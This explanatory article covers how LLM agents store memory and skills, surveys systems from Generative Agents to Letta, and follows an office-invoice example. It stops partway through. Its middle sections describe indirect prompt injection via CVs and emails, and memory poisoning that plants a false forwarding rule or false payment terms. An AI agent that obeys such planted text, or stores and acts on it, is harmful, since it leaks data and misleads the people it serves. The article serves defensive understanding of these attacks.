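# Semantic memory and skills in LLM agents, and the safety problems they bring

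## What memory, skills and tools do in an agent

An LLM agent is a computer program that carries out a task in several steps, using a large language model to decide each one. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. Since 2023 developers have added memory, which keeps facts and past experience from one session to the next, and skills, which are packages of written instructions for particular kinds of task. Both consist mostly of text that the agent later feeds back to the model, sometimes months after it was written, and this text can change what the agent does. Anyone who contributed to the text therefore has some influence over the agent, and most of the safety problems of memory and skills follow from that.

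### The model and the program around it

A language model continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each new one is a likely successor to everything before it. The model keeps nothing between calls, so *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, describes language models as stateless. For a model to use on Tuesday what a user typed on Monday, another program has to store Monday's text and include it in the model's input.

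The agent runtime is the program around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The context is all the text the model can read at one step: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the results of earlier actions and whatever the runtime has fetched from storage. At each step, the runtime fills a template with this text, sends it to the model and parses the output, which may be an answer for the user or a tool call. A tool is a function that lets the model read from or act on the outside world, such as a mailbox search or a command that sends a message. The model writes only the function's name and arguments. The runtime then executes the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer.

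A session is one such stretch of work, with its own context. When it ends, the runtime discards or summarizes the context. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that has to relearn the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. According to Du, a bigger context only postpones the problem, because cost rises steeply with length and models recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

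### Retrieve, act, write

An LLM agent might work as an office assistant at a small company. The office manager types, "Halden Paper is asking about invoice 1182. Tell them when we will pay." The assistant needs the supplier's payment terms, which it stored in an earlier session. It also needs the company's procedure for invoices and a way to send email.

Agents with memory handle such a request in a cycle, for which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, supply a compact notation. Sessions carry the numbers t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before session t begins, the runtime retrieves:

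c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request, and M_{t-1} is the memory store as the previous session left it. ρ (rho) is the retrieval procedure, such as a search for the few closest entries or a walk through a graph of linked notes. The result, c_t, is the retrieved context, which the runtime joins to the request before the model starts to reason. The store starts empty, so M_0 = ∅.

Then the agent acts. The record of the session is τ_t (tau), a sequence that begins with the request x_t and ends with the final response r_t. Between them stand the agent's actions a_{t,1}, a_{t,2} and so on, each followed by an observation o_{t,1}, o_{t,2}, which is the text that came back from the tool. The number of actions differs from session to session, since the model settles when to stop. After the response the runtime writes:

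M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

The update U, or memory write, takes the old store and the record of the session and produces the new store. It can be a plain copy, but in many systems a language model extracts what looks useful, merges it with older entries, and rewrites or deletes some of them. This is called consolidation.

The next session reads only what U kept from τ_t and ρ then selected. A sentence from session 1 that reaches session 3 through memory has therefore survived two writes, U(U(∅, τ_1), τ_2), and then been selected for c_3. Because τ_t includes observations, U can store anything the agent reads during a task, including an email from a stranger. Du writes the same loop with an update after every step, which fits agents that save notes in the middle of a task, and points out that the agent's decisions affect what is stored, which in turn affects its later decisions. One bad write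 can therefore spoil many later steps.

### Kinds of memory, and two meanings of "semantic"

The names for the kinds of memory in the store come from psychology. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, trace "episodic" and "semantic" memory to Tulving in 1972 and "procedural" memory to Cohen and Squire in 1980. In an agent, episodic memory holds records of particular past events or task attempts. Semantic memory holds facts and general knowledge without the episode in which the agent learned them. In Du's example of episodic memory becoming semantic, records that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February become the single fact that the user prefers day before month. Procedural memory is stored knowledge of how to do a task, and skills are its most explicit form. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* adds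 working memory, the information the agent is currently using, which for most purposes is the context.

The boundary between semantic and episodic memory is loose. Reflexion, a 2023 agent that writes itself notes after failed attempts, is an example of semantic memory in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) and of episodic memory in Du's survey. How each kind of entry should age matters more for an agent's behaviour. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fact should remain until newer evidence replaces it, while the record of an event may fade, and that the 2023 framework names the two kinds of memory without giving them different rules. If Halden Paper moves from 30-day to 14-day terms, the assistant must replace the old entry at once, even if it used that entry recently.

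"Semantic" has a second use, unrelated to facts, in the term "semantic retrieval", which means finding stored text by closeness of meaning. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The runtime converts the request in the same way and fetches the nearest entries. This is one possible form of ρ, and it works on any kind of memory. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, used it to look up skills. Semantic memory can also work without semantic retrieval, as when the runtime loads a short file of facts whole at the start of every session.

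*Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that searching by meaning can return a related item instead of the exact one, and that keyword search works better for identifiers and version numbers. For example, a query about invoice 1182 might well return invoice 1128. The distance between two vectors also doesn't show whether an entry is true or who supplied it.

### Tools, skills and facts

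A tool lets the agent do something, a skill describes how to do a task, and a fact is something the agent takes to be true. For the office assistant, the function that sends email is a tool, the invoice procedure is a skill, and Halden Paper's payment terms are facts.

*SoK*, a systematic review of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), compares the first two to a system call and a library routine. A system call asks the operating system for one basic operation, while a library routine combines many operations and contains the logic for doing so. The review defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy, or the steps in prose or code, T is the test for when the work is done, and R is the interface, with a name, parameters and a return value. For the invoice skill, C would be that a message concerns a supplier's invoice, and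 T that a reply has gone out. An agent needs C to determine when to use the skill, and whatever invoked the skill needs T to determine when to carry on. Skills in use are often less fully specified. The format that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) requires a name and a description at the head of an instruction file, and leaves the model to judge when the task is done unless the skill's author spells it out.

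Whether something is a skill does not depend on whether it contains code. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) excludes a standing instruction to format every answer in a certain way, because it is present in every context. A written procedure for reworking one kind of web code counts as a skill, since the runtime loads it only when such code turns up. A bare web-search function is a tool, but it becomes a skill when it is wrapped in logic that inspects errors, falls back to an archived copy when a page fails to load, and then extracts the text.

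A developer can inspect a tool's input and output format before anyone uses it, but Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable in advance. A skill written in prose is hard to verify because its effect depends on how the model interprets the instructions amid everything else in the context. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* had already called writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other stores, since a new procedure can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert what its designers intended. But the gap in risk is narrower than that ranking implies when facts and skills are both text. For example, "Always copy the accountant on Halden's invoices" may be stored as a user preference, but it also works as a step in a procedure.

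### One invoice, step by step

The table follows the office manager's request through a single session. It shows the skill loading in the order Anthropic describes. The system prompt contains the names and descriptions of all installed skills from the start, and the model fetches a skill's full text when that skill seems relevant.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
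| Start of session | System prompt | The assistant's developer |
| Start of session | Descriptions of the tools for reading files, reading email and sending email | The tools' developers |
| Start of session | Name and description of the invoice skill | An employee in the finance department |
| Retrieval, c_t | "Halden Paper: payment due 30 days after invoice date" | A language model, in an earlier memory write, from an email by the supplier |
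| Request, x_t | The question about invoice 1182 | The office manager |
| First action: read the skill | Full instructions: take the invoice date from the supplier's email, add the payment terms, reply with the due date | The finance employee |
| Second action: open the email | Halden Paper's message, with an invoice dated 3 March | The supplier, or whoever controls its mailbox |
| Third action: send the reply | Recipient, subject and a message promising payment on 2 April | The model |
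| Result of the third action | Confirmation of delivery | The mail program |
| Response, r_t | A note to the manager that the reply has gone out | The model |

When the session closes, U might add an episodic entry: on this date the company promised to pay invoice 1182 on 2 April.

The manager wrote one of the ten rows. A model chose the words of the retrieved entry, and the supplier provided its content. Unless the store also records the entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and which steps it passed through, the runtime cannot distinguish it from terms that the manager typed in. The skill's text enters the context as the result of a file read, by much the same route as the supplier's email, yet the assistant should follow the skill and only take information from the email.

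### Instructions and data in one stream

The runtime joins these ten pieces into one sequence of tokens for the model. Markers show where the system prompt, a user's turn or a tool result begins, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model learns to parse them (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Developers intend the model to rank system prompts above user messages and to treat tool results as information, never as instructions (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). The model has to learn this ranking in training.

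Ye and colleagues also measured how well models keep track of the markers. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text under different markers so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the marker. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers assigned passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so wording had more influence than the markers. This was a case study of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same tendency in others. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where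 they detected the most.

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models may never have an equivalent remedy, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions to enforce. He advises developers to limit what a system can do when an injection succeeds.

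That judgement applies to current models, and it does not mean they obey whatever they read. Developers mark outside text as data and train models to give priority to genuine instructions, which helps. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested carried it out in 0–2% of runs, but gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. They suspect the models resist largely because they are familiar with known attacks, and they point out that human testers routinely reach 100% success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

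In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a good chance that it will process the document. In the office, the equivalent would be a passage in a supplier's email written to the assistant instead of the manager.

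Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. Without memory, the attacker's text leaves the context when the session ends. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice. The attacker adds text to a single observation in one session and doesn't change the requests, the system prompt or the memory program. That observation belongs to τ_t, so U can turn it into an entry in M_t, and ρ can return the entry in any later session.

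AAIF concludes from cases like this that a web page is a source, a note about it may become a memory, and neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction merely by persisting. This rule addresses the forwarding preference but helps less against a false statement. Suppose an email misstates Halden Paper's payment terms as 7 days and the assistant stores that. The entry contains no command, but at the next invoice the assistant will retrieve it, follow the finance department's skill correctly and promise payment three weeks early.

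## 2023: the first agents with retrieved memories and skill libraries

Between April and October 2023, researchers published three systems that later agents still borrow much from. Generative Agents recorded what simulated villagers saw and searched the record before each decision. Voyager wrote small programs for playing Minecraft and kept the ones that worked. MemGPT let a chat model move text between its context and outside storage. At its release, GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens at once, or roughly 140 chat messages, so anything longer had to be stored elsewhere. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date.

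### Embeddings and cosine similarity

All three systems could search stored text by meaning. To measure how close two texts are, the runtime takes the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 usually means the texts are barely related.

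Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The question "When do we pay Halden Paper?" gets (2, 0), a note that Halden Paper's terms are 30 days gets (4, 3), and a note about printer toner gets (0, 3). For the question and the payment note, the products of the matching numbers add up to 8 and the vectors' lengths are 2 and 5, so the cosine is 8/(2 × 5), or 0.8. For the question and the toner note, the cosine is 0. Doubling the payment note's vector to (8, 6) would leave its cosine at 0.8, because cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

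### Generative Agents and the memory stream

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used this measure in Smallville, a simulated village where GPT-3.5 controlled 25 characters. Each character had a memory stream, a running list in plain English of what it had perceived, done and planned. A typical entry was "The refrigerator is empty." Each entry held only its text and the times it was created and last retrieved.

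The stream soon outgrew the context, and summarising it worked badly. Asked what she was passionate about, a café worker named Isabella gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness when the model saw a summary of all her experiences. When the runtime retrieved a few relevant entries instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events. To choose those entries, the runtime gave every memory a score:

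score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the runtime last retrieved the entry, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a whole number that the model assigns when the runtime stores the entry, from 1 for something mundane, like brushing teeth, to 10 for something like a break-up. Relevance is the cosine between the entry's embedding and that of the current situation. These quantities have different ranges, so the runtime rescales each one with (x − min) / (max − min), which gives the lowest entry 0 and the highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The runtime then adds the highest-scoring entries to the context until no more fit.

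In this example, which uses invented numbers, the office assistant with the Halden Paper invoice needs the supplier's payment terms. Its store has three entries. The runtime last retrieved the 30-day terms 200 hours ago, a note about the manager's taste in emails 2 hours ago, and an emailed claim of 7-day terms 10 hours ago. Each cell below gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
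|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Paper's terms are 30 days | 0.367 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.60 |
| The manager likes short emails | 0.990 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Halden Paper's terms have changed to 7 days | 0.951 → 0.94 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 2.84 |

The 7-day claim ranks well ahead because it is relevant and recent, and a change of terms sounds more important than the terms themselves. If the context had room for both claims, the model would have to choose between them.

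The score doesn't depend on who wrote the memory. The claim scores 2.84 whether Halden's accountant or a fraudster sent the email. An entry's text may name its source, but the entry has no separate field for it. Whoever writes the text also has some influence on its rank, because the runtime derives both importance and relevance from the wording. Each retrieval resets the entry's recency, so an entry that is retrieved once has an advantage the next time.

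### Reflection, and what happened in Smallville

With retrieval alone, the characters were poor at drawing conclusions. When Klaus, a student, had to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection, an early form of consolidation. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the runtime gives the model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for three high-level questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for insights that cite the entries supporting them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The runtime stores each insight in the same stream, with pointers to the cited entries. With reflections available,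 Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

The pointers partly record a reflection's provenance, since a developer can follow them back to the observations beneath it. The pointers don't affect the retrieval score, though, and the model can use one reflection as evidence for the next. A confident general statement can therefore depend on a false observation several layers below it.

In the evaluation, 100 people ranked the characters' interview answers by how believable they were, and a rating system like the one for chess players turned the rankings into scores. The full system scored 29.9. Without reflection it scored 26.9, without reflection and planning 25.6, and with no access to the memory stream 21.2. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0, which was not significantly different from the version without memory. These scores measure whether an answer seems in character,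 so an answer based on a false memory can still score well. Retrieval also failed in ordinary ways. For example, a villager named Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

A two-day run of the whole village is more relevant to safety because it shows how a false rumour could spread between agents. At the start only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party, because the researchers had put the plan in her memory. Two days later 13 of the 25 characters knew, and Park and colleagues found the stored conversation in which each of the other 12 had heard about it. Five of those 12 came to the party.

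Isabella's own memory drifted as well. Other characters suggested additions to the party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Eventually, without anyone intending it, she came to describe herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was the training that makes chat models cooperative.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) counts Generative Agents among three foundational memory systems, but argues that compressing memory often matters more than accumulating it.

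### MemGPT: a model that manages its own context

In Generative Agents, fixed rules determined what the agent stored and retrieved. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) gave the model much of that control. It borrowed virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context serves as the fast memory and a database serves as the disk.

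The context has three parts. Read-only system instructions explain the memory system and its functions to the model. The working context, a fixed-size block, holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona, and the model can change it only through function calls. The third part is a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the context, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds any other text that the model saves or a user uploads.

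When the context is about 70% full, the runtime inserts a warning. The model can then call a function to copy important information into the working context or archival storage. At 100%, the runtime removes a batch of messages from the queue (for example, half the context's worth) and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The originals remain in recall storage. If the model needs one later, it calls a search function, and the runtime adds the results to the queue a page at a time. The model can also have the runtime run it again immediately after a function call, so it can chain several searches before answering.

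The runtime checks that each function call is valid and returns an error if, for example, the working context is full. It checks only the form of the call, so a model that has just read the email about 7-day terms could overwrite the 30-day entry with a valid call. If that entry is in the working context, the false terms are then in the model's input at every step, without any retrieval.

In their main test of recall, Packer and colleagues asked questions about things that had come up in five-session conversations, and another language model graded the answers. GPT-4 alone got 32.1% right, and GPT-4 with MemGPT got 92.5%. MemGPT raised GPT-3.5's score from 38.7% to 66.9%.

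The comparison favored MemGPT, which could search the full text of the five sessions, while the plain models were given only a lossy summary. Each session had about a dozen messages, so a whole conversation had around 60, and the researchers estimated that GPT-4 had room for about 140. The experiment shows that searching a complete record works better than reading a summary of it, but it didn't compare searching with reading the whole record, which GPT-4 could have done.

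Another test gives better evidence that the function calls themselves help. Packer and colleagues made 140 pairs of random identifiers, which filled roughly the whole of GPT-4's context. The value of one pair could be the key to another, so finding an answer could take several lookups. GPT-4 alone failed every case that needed three or more lookups after the first, while MemGPT with GPT-4 stayed accurate with up to four by looking up one pair at a time. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo, MemGPT began to fail at two extra lookups because the model stopped searching too early. In a test with Wikipedia articles, the embedding search often ranked the right article below the first dozen results, and the model again often stopped before it had gone through the full list.

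MemGPT later became the Letta platform. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats MemGPT as the foundational work in a line of memory systems modelled on operating systems.

### Voyager: skills that an agent wrote for itself

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, applied retrieval to procedures. Their agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. Its only overall goal was to discover as many different things as possible, and it acted by writing JavaScript programs that steered a game character. One round of learning goes as follows:

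1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, based on the character's belongings, its surroundings and its earlier successes and failures.
2. GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for the task. The runtime combines it with feedback from the game, embeds the result and retrieves the five closest skills from the library.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, with those five skills in its context.
4. The runtime executes the program in the game and collects the feedback, for example that the character needs two more planks, along with any errors in the code.
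5. A separate instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the character's new state and judges whether the task is done. If it isn't, the critic suggests a correction and GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful attempts the agent moves on to another task.
6. If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program. The runtime adds the program to the library and files it under the embedding of that description.

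New skills can call old ones. For instance, the program for fighting a zombie can call the one for crafting a stone sword when the character has no sword.

The critic checked programs before they were stored, a step the other two systems lacked. But it judged only the outcome, not the code, so a program that completed its task and also did something unwanted could still enter the library. It also made obvious mistakes, such as failing to recognise that a character holding spider string had beaten a spider. The agent retrieves programs by their descriptions, so it can retrieve a badly described program for the wrong task.

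In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with, and it made wooden tools 15.3 times faster. The other agents were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion, and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. All three were designed for text tasks, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. The skill library explains very little of the speedup with wooden tools. AutoGPT needed 92 rounds on average to make one, Voyager needed 6, and Voyager without its library needed 7. The library made more difference for iron tools, which took 21 rounds with it and 29 without. Only the complete system made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

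The skill library made a bigger difference when the agent was placed in a new world. Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, generated a new map and gave the agent four tasks it had not attempted before. The table gives the average number of rounds to success and the number of successful attempts out of three.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
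|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) | none (0/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3/3) | 30 (3/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Compass | 18 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) | 30 (2/3) | none (0/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the stored skills mostly saved time, cutting the number of rounds by 22% to 47%, depending on the task. Three attempts per task is a small sample. The library also helped AutoGPT, which failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library, so one agent could use skills that another had written. Wang and colleagues called the library a plug-and-play asset.

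They also removed or replaced the system's other parts to see what each contributed. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of discovered items by 93%, because many tasks are too hard when attempted out of order, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. Without the skill library, the agent's progress levelled off in the later stages. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. The library was therefore one useful part among several, and its value depended on a capable model to write the skills and a critic to reject the failures.

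*VoyagerVision* (2025) extended the system with visual input, and the idea of agents writing their own skills spread beyond games in 2025 and 2026.

### A common framework

In September 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA) proposed a common vocabulary for describing such agents. It drew on decades of AI research, particularly Soar, a program that stored rules, facts and past events separately and could create new rules. The framework divides an agent's memory into four kinds (working, episodic, semantic and procedural) and also classifies its possible actions.

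External actions, called grounding, affect the world outside the agent, such as moving a robot, talking to a person, or using a website. Internal actions affect only the agent's memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to derive new text from the contents of working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent plans by retrieving and reasoning, then carries out a grounding or learning action.

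Under this scheme, ReAct can reason and act but has no long-term memory to read from or write to. Voyager, which has procedural memory, and Generative Agents, which has episodic and semantic memory, can both do everything on the list. MemGPT appeared a month after the framework and fits it easily, since its search functions count as retrieval and its save functions count as learning.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* treats saving a memory as a deliberate action, like sending an email, that a designer can permit or forbid. Most agents at the time wrote to memory on a fixed schedule. The paper also noted that agents with memory read back text they had produced themselves, whereas earlier retrieval systems only read collections that people had written. Researchers had hardly studied how agents should correct or delete their own stored text.

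According to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, the framework had become the standard reference for reasoning about agent memory by 2026.

### What designers assumed about stored text

Park and colleagues gave the most direct warning of the time when they mentioned "memory hacking", in which someone uses a carefully crafted conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened. They did not test this, and expected agents to adopt whatever protections were developed for language models. They recommended that platforms log inputs and outputs, mainly to deter people from using the agents for misinformation and targeted persuasion.

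The experiments gave little reason to worry about safety. Smallville was a game, and Wang and colleagues described Minecraft as safe and harmless, though they added that physical robots would need safety constraints. Packer and colleagues filled MemGPT's memory with role-played chats, Wikipedia articles and random identifiers. None of the experiments included an attacker trying to plant content in an agent's memory or skill library.

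*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* comes closest to stating the assumption. It distinguishes an agent from its environment partly by control. Wikipedia is external because other users may change it unexpectedly, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to is controllable, so it can count as internal memory. This test considers who can write to the store but not who supplied the content. In the office, only the assistant's runtime writes to its memory, yet the fraudster's 7-day terms can still be stored there.

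The same work includes a precaution that would have helped. Its example shopping assistant can write to its record of dealings with customers but can only read the list of goods and its own code, so a customer who lied about a price could not change the list. The lie would still go into the record of that customer's visit, and the assistant would read it when the customer returned.

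## 2024 and 2025: memory systems that decide what to store

Generative Agents kept everything its characters perceived, and MemGPT kept every message. Logs like these don't resolve contradictions. When a supplier changes its payment terms, the old and new terms both stay in the log, and the model has to work out which ones apply each time a search returns them. In 2024 and 2025, developers built systems in which a language model does some of this work when storing new information, by deciding what to keep and how to combine it with existing entries.

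According to *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), memory differs from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and long contexts because it requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. In RAG, the runtime searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the context. A long context lets the model read more text at once.

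The same invented example shows how the main designs differ. The office assistant has stored Halden Paper's payment terms as 30 days. On 10 March an email from Halden announces that invoices dated 1 April or later will be due in 14 days, and the assistant tells the office manager. On 2 April the manager asks when to pay an invoice dated 25 March. The 30-day terms still apply to that invoice, so payment is due on 24 April. An assistant that applied the new terms would give the due date as 8 April, and the company would pay 16 days early.

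### Mem0: extracted facts

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a system that processes a conversation two messages at a time, usually a user's message and the assistant's reply. For each pair, the runtime assembles a prompt:

P = (S, {m_{t-n}, …, m_{t-2}}, m_{t-1}, m_t)

S is a summary of the whole conversation, m_{t-1} and m_t are the new pair of messages, and the messages in braces are the ones just before that pair. A language model reads P and lists the facts in the new pair that are worth keeping. Here it might list only that Halden Paper's terms are 14 days for invoices dated from 1 April. The fact now comes from a conversation between the manager and the assistant, although it originated with the supplier.

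The runtime then fetches the stored memories closest in meaning to the new fact (ten in the published experiments), and the model chooses one of four operations. ADD creates an entry, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

The answer on 2 April depends on that choice. With UPDATE, a single entry can hold both sets of terms and the date of the change. But the model may classify the new terms as a contradiction and delete the 30-day entry. A search on 2 April then returns only the 14-day terms. If that entry still includes "from 1 April", the assistant can infer that the new terms don't cover the invoice, but it has no record of the terms that do. A variant of Mem0 stores facts as a graph and marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

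### A-MEM: notes that revise one another

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short notes on linked cards. Each note in the system holds the original text of an interaction and its time. A language model adds keywords, tags and a short description of the context. The note also has a list of links to other notes and an embedding of both the original text and the model's additions.

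When the exchange about the new terms arrives, the runtime creates a note with keywords such as "Halden Paper" and "payment terms" and finds the most similar existing notes by cosine similarity. The model decides which of these to link to the new note and whether to revise their keywords, tags and descriptions. For example, it might change the description of the 30-day note from "a supplier's current terms" to "terms for invoices dated before 1 April". The revised note replaces its earlier version. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code uses one model call to write the new note and a second to do all the linking and revising.

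On 2 April the runtime fetches the notes closest to the manager's question, usually ten. These should include both Halden notes with their original text, so the assistant has the information it needs. But if the model had described the 30-day note simply as "outdated", the assistant might ignore terms that still apply. A new note can change how the agent interprets an old one, even when the old one was correct. The model's wording also affects which notes a search finds, because the embedding includes it.

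### Zep and Graphiti: facts with dates

Zep is a commercial memory service built on the open-source engine Graphiti. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the service's store as a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people and companies, and whose edges are facts that relate two entities. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", which relates a person to a product. Graphiti also keeps each original message and links it to the facts derived from it, so a developer can trace a fact back to its source.

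The write for Halden's new terms goes as follows:

1. The runtime stores the message and the time it was sent.
2. A model extracts the entities, with the four previous messages as background. The runtime looks for existing entities with similar names, and the model judges whether this Halden Paper is one of them.
3. The model extracts the fact that Halden gives the company 14 days to pay, and works out from the message when this becomes true.
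4. The model compares the new fact with related ones. Where two facts contradict each other over the same period, the runtime ends the old one at the moment the new one begins.

Each fact carries four times. Two of them describe the world and two describe the database.

| Time | 30-day terms | 14-day terms |
|---|---|---|
| Became true (t_valid) | 5 January | 1 April |
| Stopped being true (t_invalid) | 1 April | none |
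| Graphiti stored it (t′_created) | 8 January | 10 March |
| Graphiti marked it as superseded (t′_expired) | 10 March | none |

On 2 April the runtime searches by meaning, by keyword and along the graph's edges, and gives the model the facts it finds, with their dates. The assistant can then match the invoice of 25 March to the 30-day terms. The search itself doesn't use the dates, a weakness that *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises, so the model has to compare them. This may be difficult for smaller models. In tests by Rasmussen and colleagues on facts that had changed, GPT-4o scored 83.3% with Zep and 78.2% with the full history, but GPT-4o-mini scored 74.4% with Zep and 76.9% with the full history.

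Graphiti always gives priority to newer information, so a mistaken email can make it mark a correct fact as no longer valid, although the old fact and both messages stay in the graph for someone to check. However, AAIF cites a January 2026 user report that Graphiti keeps earlier versions of relationships but can overwrite an entity's attributes. If Graphiti had stored the payment terms as an attribute of Halden Paper, the 30-day term might have been lost.

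Zep's graph takes up a lot of space. Chhikara and colleagues, who work for its competitor Mem0, measured more than 600,000 tokens of stored text per conversation for Zep and about 7,000 for Mem0.

### Letta: a core memory that is always in context

Letta, MemGPT's successor, keeps the working context, the editable block that is always in the model's input, under the name core memory.

On 10 March the model might replace "Halden Paper: 30 days" with "Halden Paper: 30 days, or 14 for invoices dated from 1 April". When the manager's question arrives on 2 April, that line is already in the context, so the assistant doesn't need to search for it. But the block has a fixed size, so a line about one supplier leaves less room for everything else the assistant should always have in context. To save space, the model might shorten the line to "Halden Paper: 14 days", which would be wrong for the March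 invoice. The old messages outside the context would still show the original terms, but the assistant would search for them only if something indicated that the line might be wrong.

### Files written by people and by agents

Many coding and personal agents keep their memory in ordinary text files instead of a database. AGENTS.md is a file in a code repository where people write build commands, tests and conventions for any coding agent that works there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md in the same way. It also has an automatic memory, where the model writes notes about patterns, corrections and preferences it has come across. These files hold general guidance and facts, unlike skill files, which an agent loads for a matching task.

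In the office, the finance director might write "Pay invoices on the due date" in the instruction file, and the assistant might write "Halden Paper: 14 days from 1 April" in its notes. AAIF recommends keeping approved instructions, durable information and temporary notes apart, because a rule people have agreed on should carry more weight than something the agent inferred. If both are in one file, the agent's guess can be mistaken for an agreed rule.

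People can read and correct such files, and version control shows who changed a line and when. Over time, though, the files collect old decisions, duplicated facts and speculation, which makes them harder to trust.

### Searching memory or loading it all

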